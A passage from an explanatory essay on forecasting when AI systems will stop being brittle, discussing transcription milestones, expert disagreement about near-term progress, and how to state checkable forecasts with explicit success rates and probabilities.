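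This range isn't a confidence interval, because the four surveys all concern one event rather than many independent ones. Changing that event's date changes every ratio, as the table shows. The lowest ratio is also misleading, because most of the 2015 respondents evidently had a harder task in mind than Switchboard.

Choosing transcription also biases the range, because machines have achieved it under at least one interpretation, while a milestone that is never reached has no ratio to include. In August 2021, forecasters expected a score of 70.4 percent on altered pictures about ten months later, but researchers took at least 16 months to reach it. The actual time was at least about 1.6 times the forecast, a ratio that would turn a ten-year forecast into 16 years or more. This is only one short forecast, but it concerns brittleness directly, and its ratio falls outside the range from transcription.

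### Why people disagree about the next few years

Those who expect brittleness to fade soon mostly argue that the methods behind recent progress are still working. Todd names four: training larger models, rewarding them for correct answers, giving them more computing time per question and building software that lets them carry out long tasks. In March 2025 Todd predicted that all four would keep producing gains through 2028, and so far they have. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small.

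Some people who expected slower progress have changed their minds. Forecasters at FutureSearch had studied the model behind the *AI 2027* scenario and concluded that AI would take longer to surpass human programmers. They expected commercial pressures, government intervention and research bottlenecks to slow progress. A year later, FutureSearch (2026) found many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality and began revising its own predictions.

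By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI models can't learn on the job as people do. A new employee improves by hearing about their mistakes, and Patel sees no easy way to give current models this ability. If he is right, developers must prepare a model for unusual situations before they release it, and it will remain brittle in those they fail to prepare it for. The AI researcher François Chollet has become more optimistic about the pace of progress over the same period.

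Part of this disagreement is about whether training can cover so many situations that few inputs are still unusual. Results on ObjectNet suggest that it can for photographs of everyday objects, but results on altered pictures suggest that it can't when an attacker is looking for gaps in that coverage. Patel's objection matters most for jobs that depend on knowledge specific to one workplace, because no public dataset contains that knowledge.

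Progress in mathematics is good evidence that current methods can solve very hard problems. It is weaker evidence that they will end brittleness, because a mathematician can try a hundred approaches and keep the one proof that works, while a system that translates for a doctor has to be right the first time.

### Making a forecast that can be checked

A useful forecast specifies which failure will end, on which inputs, and how often the system may still fail. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser that models would be able to work alone for eight-hour days by mid-2026. They probably could, at least on software tasks, if succeeding half the time is enough. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how a January forecast that models would succeed half the time on 24-hour tasks by the end of the year already looked too low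 by early March. At an 80 percent success rate, models could handle only three-hour tasks in April, and in October Todd still considered a forecast of six hours by the end of the year on track.

Many uses need a success rate far above 80 percent. Going from 80 to 99 percent means cutting failures twentyfold, from one in five to one in a hundred, which would take more than four years if the failure rate halved every year. A forecaster who predicts only that a system will become "reliable," without specifying a success rate, could therefore be wrong by several years even after judging the pace correctly.

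Forecasts of when a system will be used need separate dates from forecasts of when it will be accurate. A hospital might have an accurate transcription system for years and still employ someone to check every record, or it might adopt a less accurate one immediately if doctors are willing to correct the mistakes.

The range should also allow for a change of method. Suppose a forecaster thinks that present methods will need 15 years to end a certain failure. Each year there is also an 8 percent chance that someone finds a better method, which would then take two years to put into practice. The chance that the failure ends within ten years is the chance that the discovery comes in the first eight:

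1 − 0.92⁸ ≈ 0.49

The median date is therefore only slightly more than ten years away, although present methods would take 15 years. There is a 15 percent chance that the failure ends within four years. The forecaster should also allow for delay, since progress with present methods may level off, as it seems to have done on altered pictures.

Recent trends are still a good place to start. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median forecast was clearly more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat that rule either. A good record over a few years may not carry over to longer forecasts. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, calls even excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

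Finally, someone has to run the test, and several of the 2016 milestones remain open partly because nobody has compared people and machines in the conditions described. A forecast about meeting transcripts could avoid this by naming a yearly test that uses 100 recordings of four people talking in English, made with one microphone across the room and including speakers with strong regional and foreign accents. The forecaster could then give the year in which a system on sale will have an even chance of making no more errors on those recordings than professional transcribers and, separately, the year by which most companies will stop paying people to check the transcripts.
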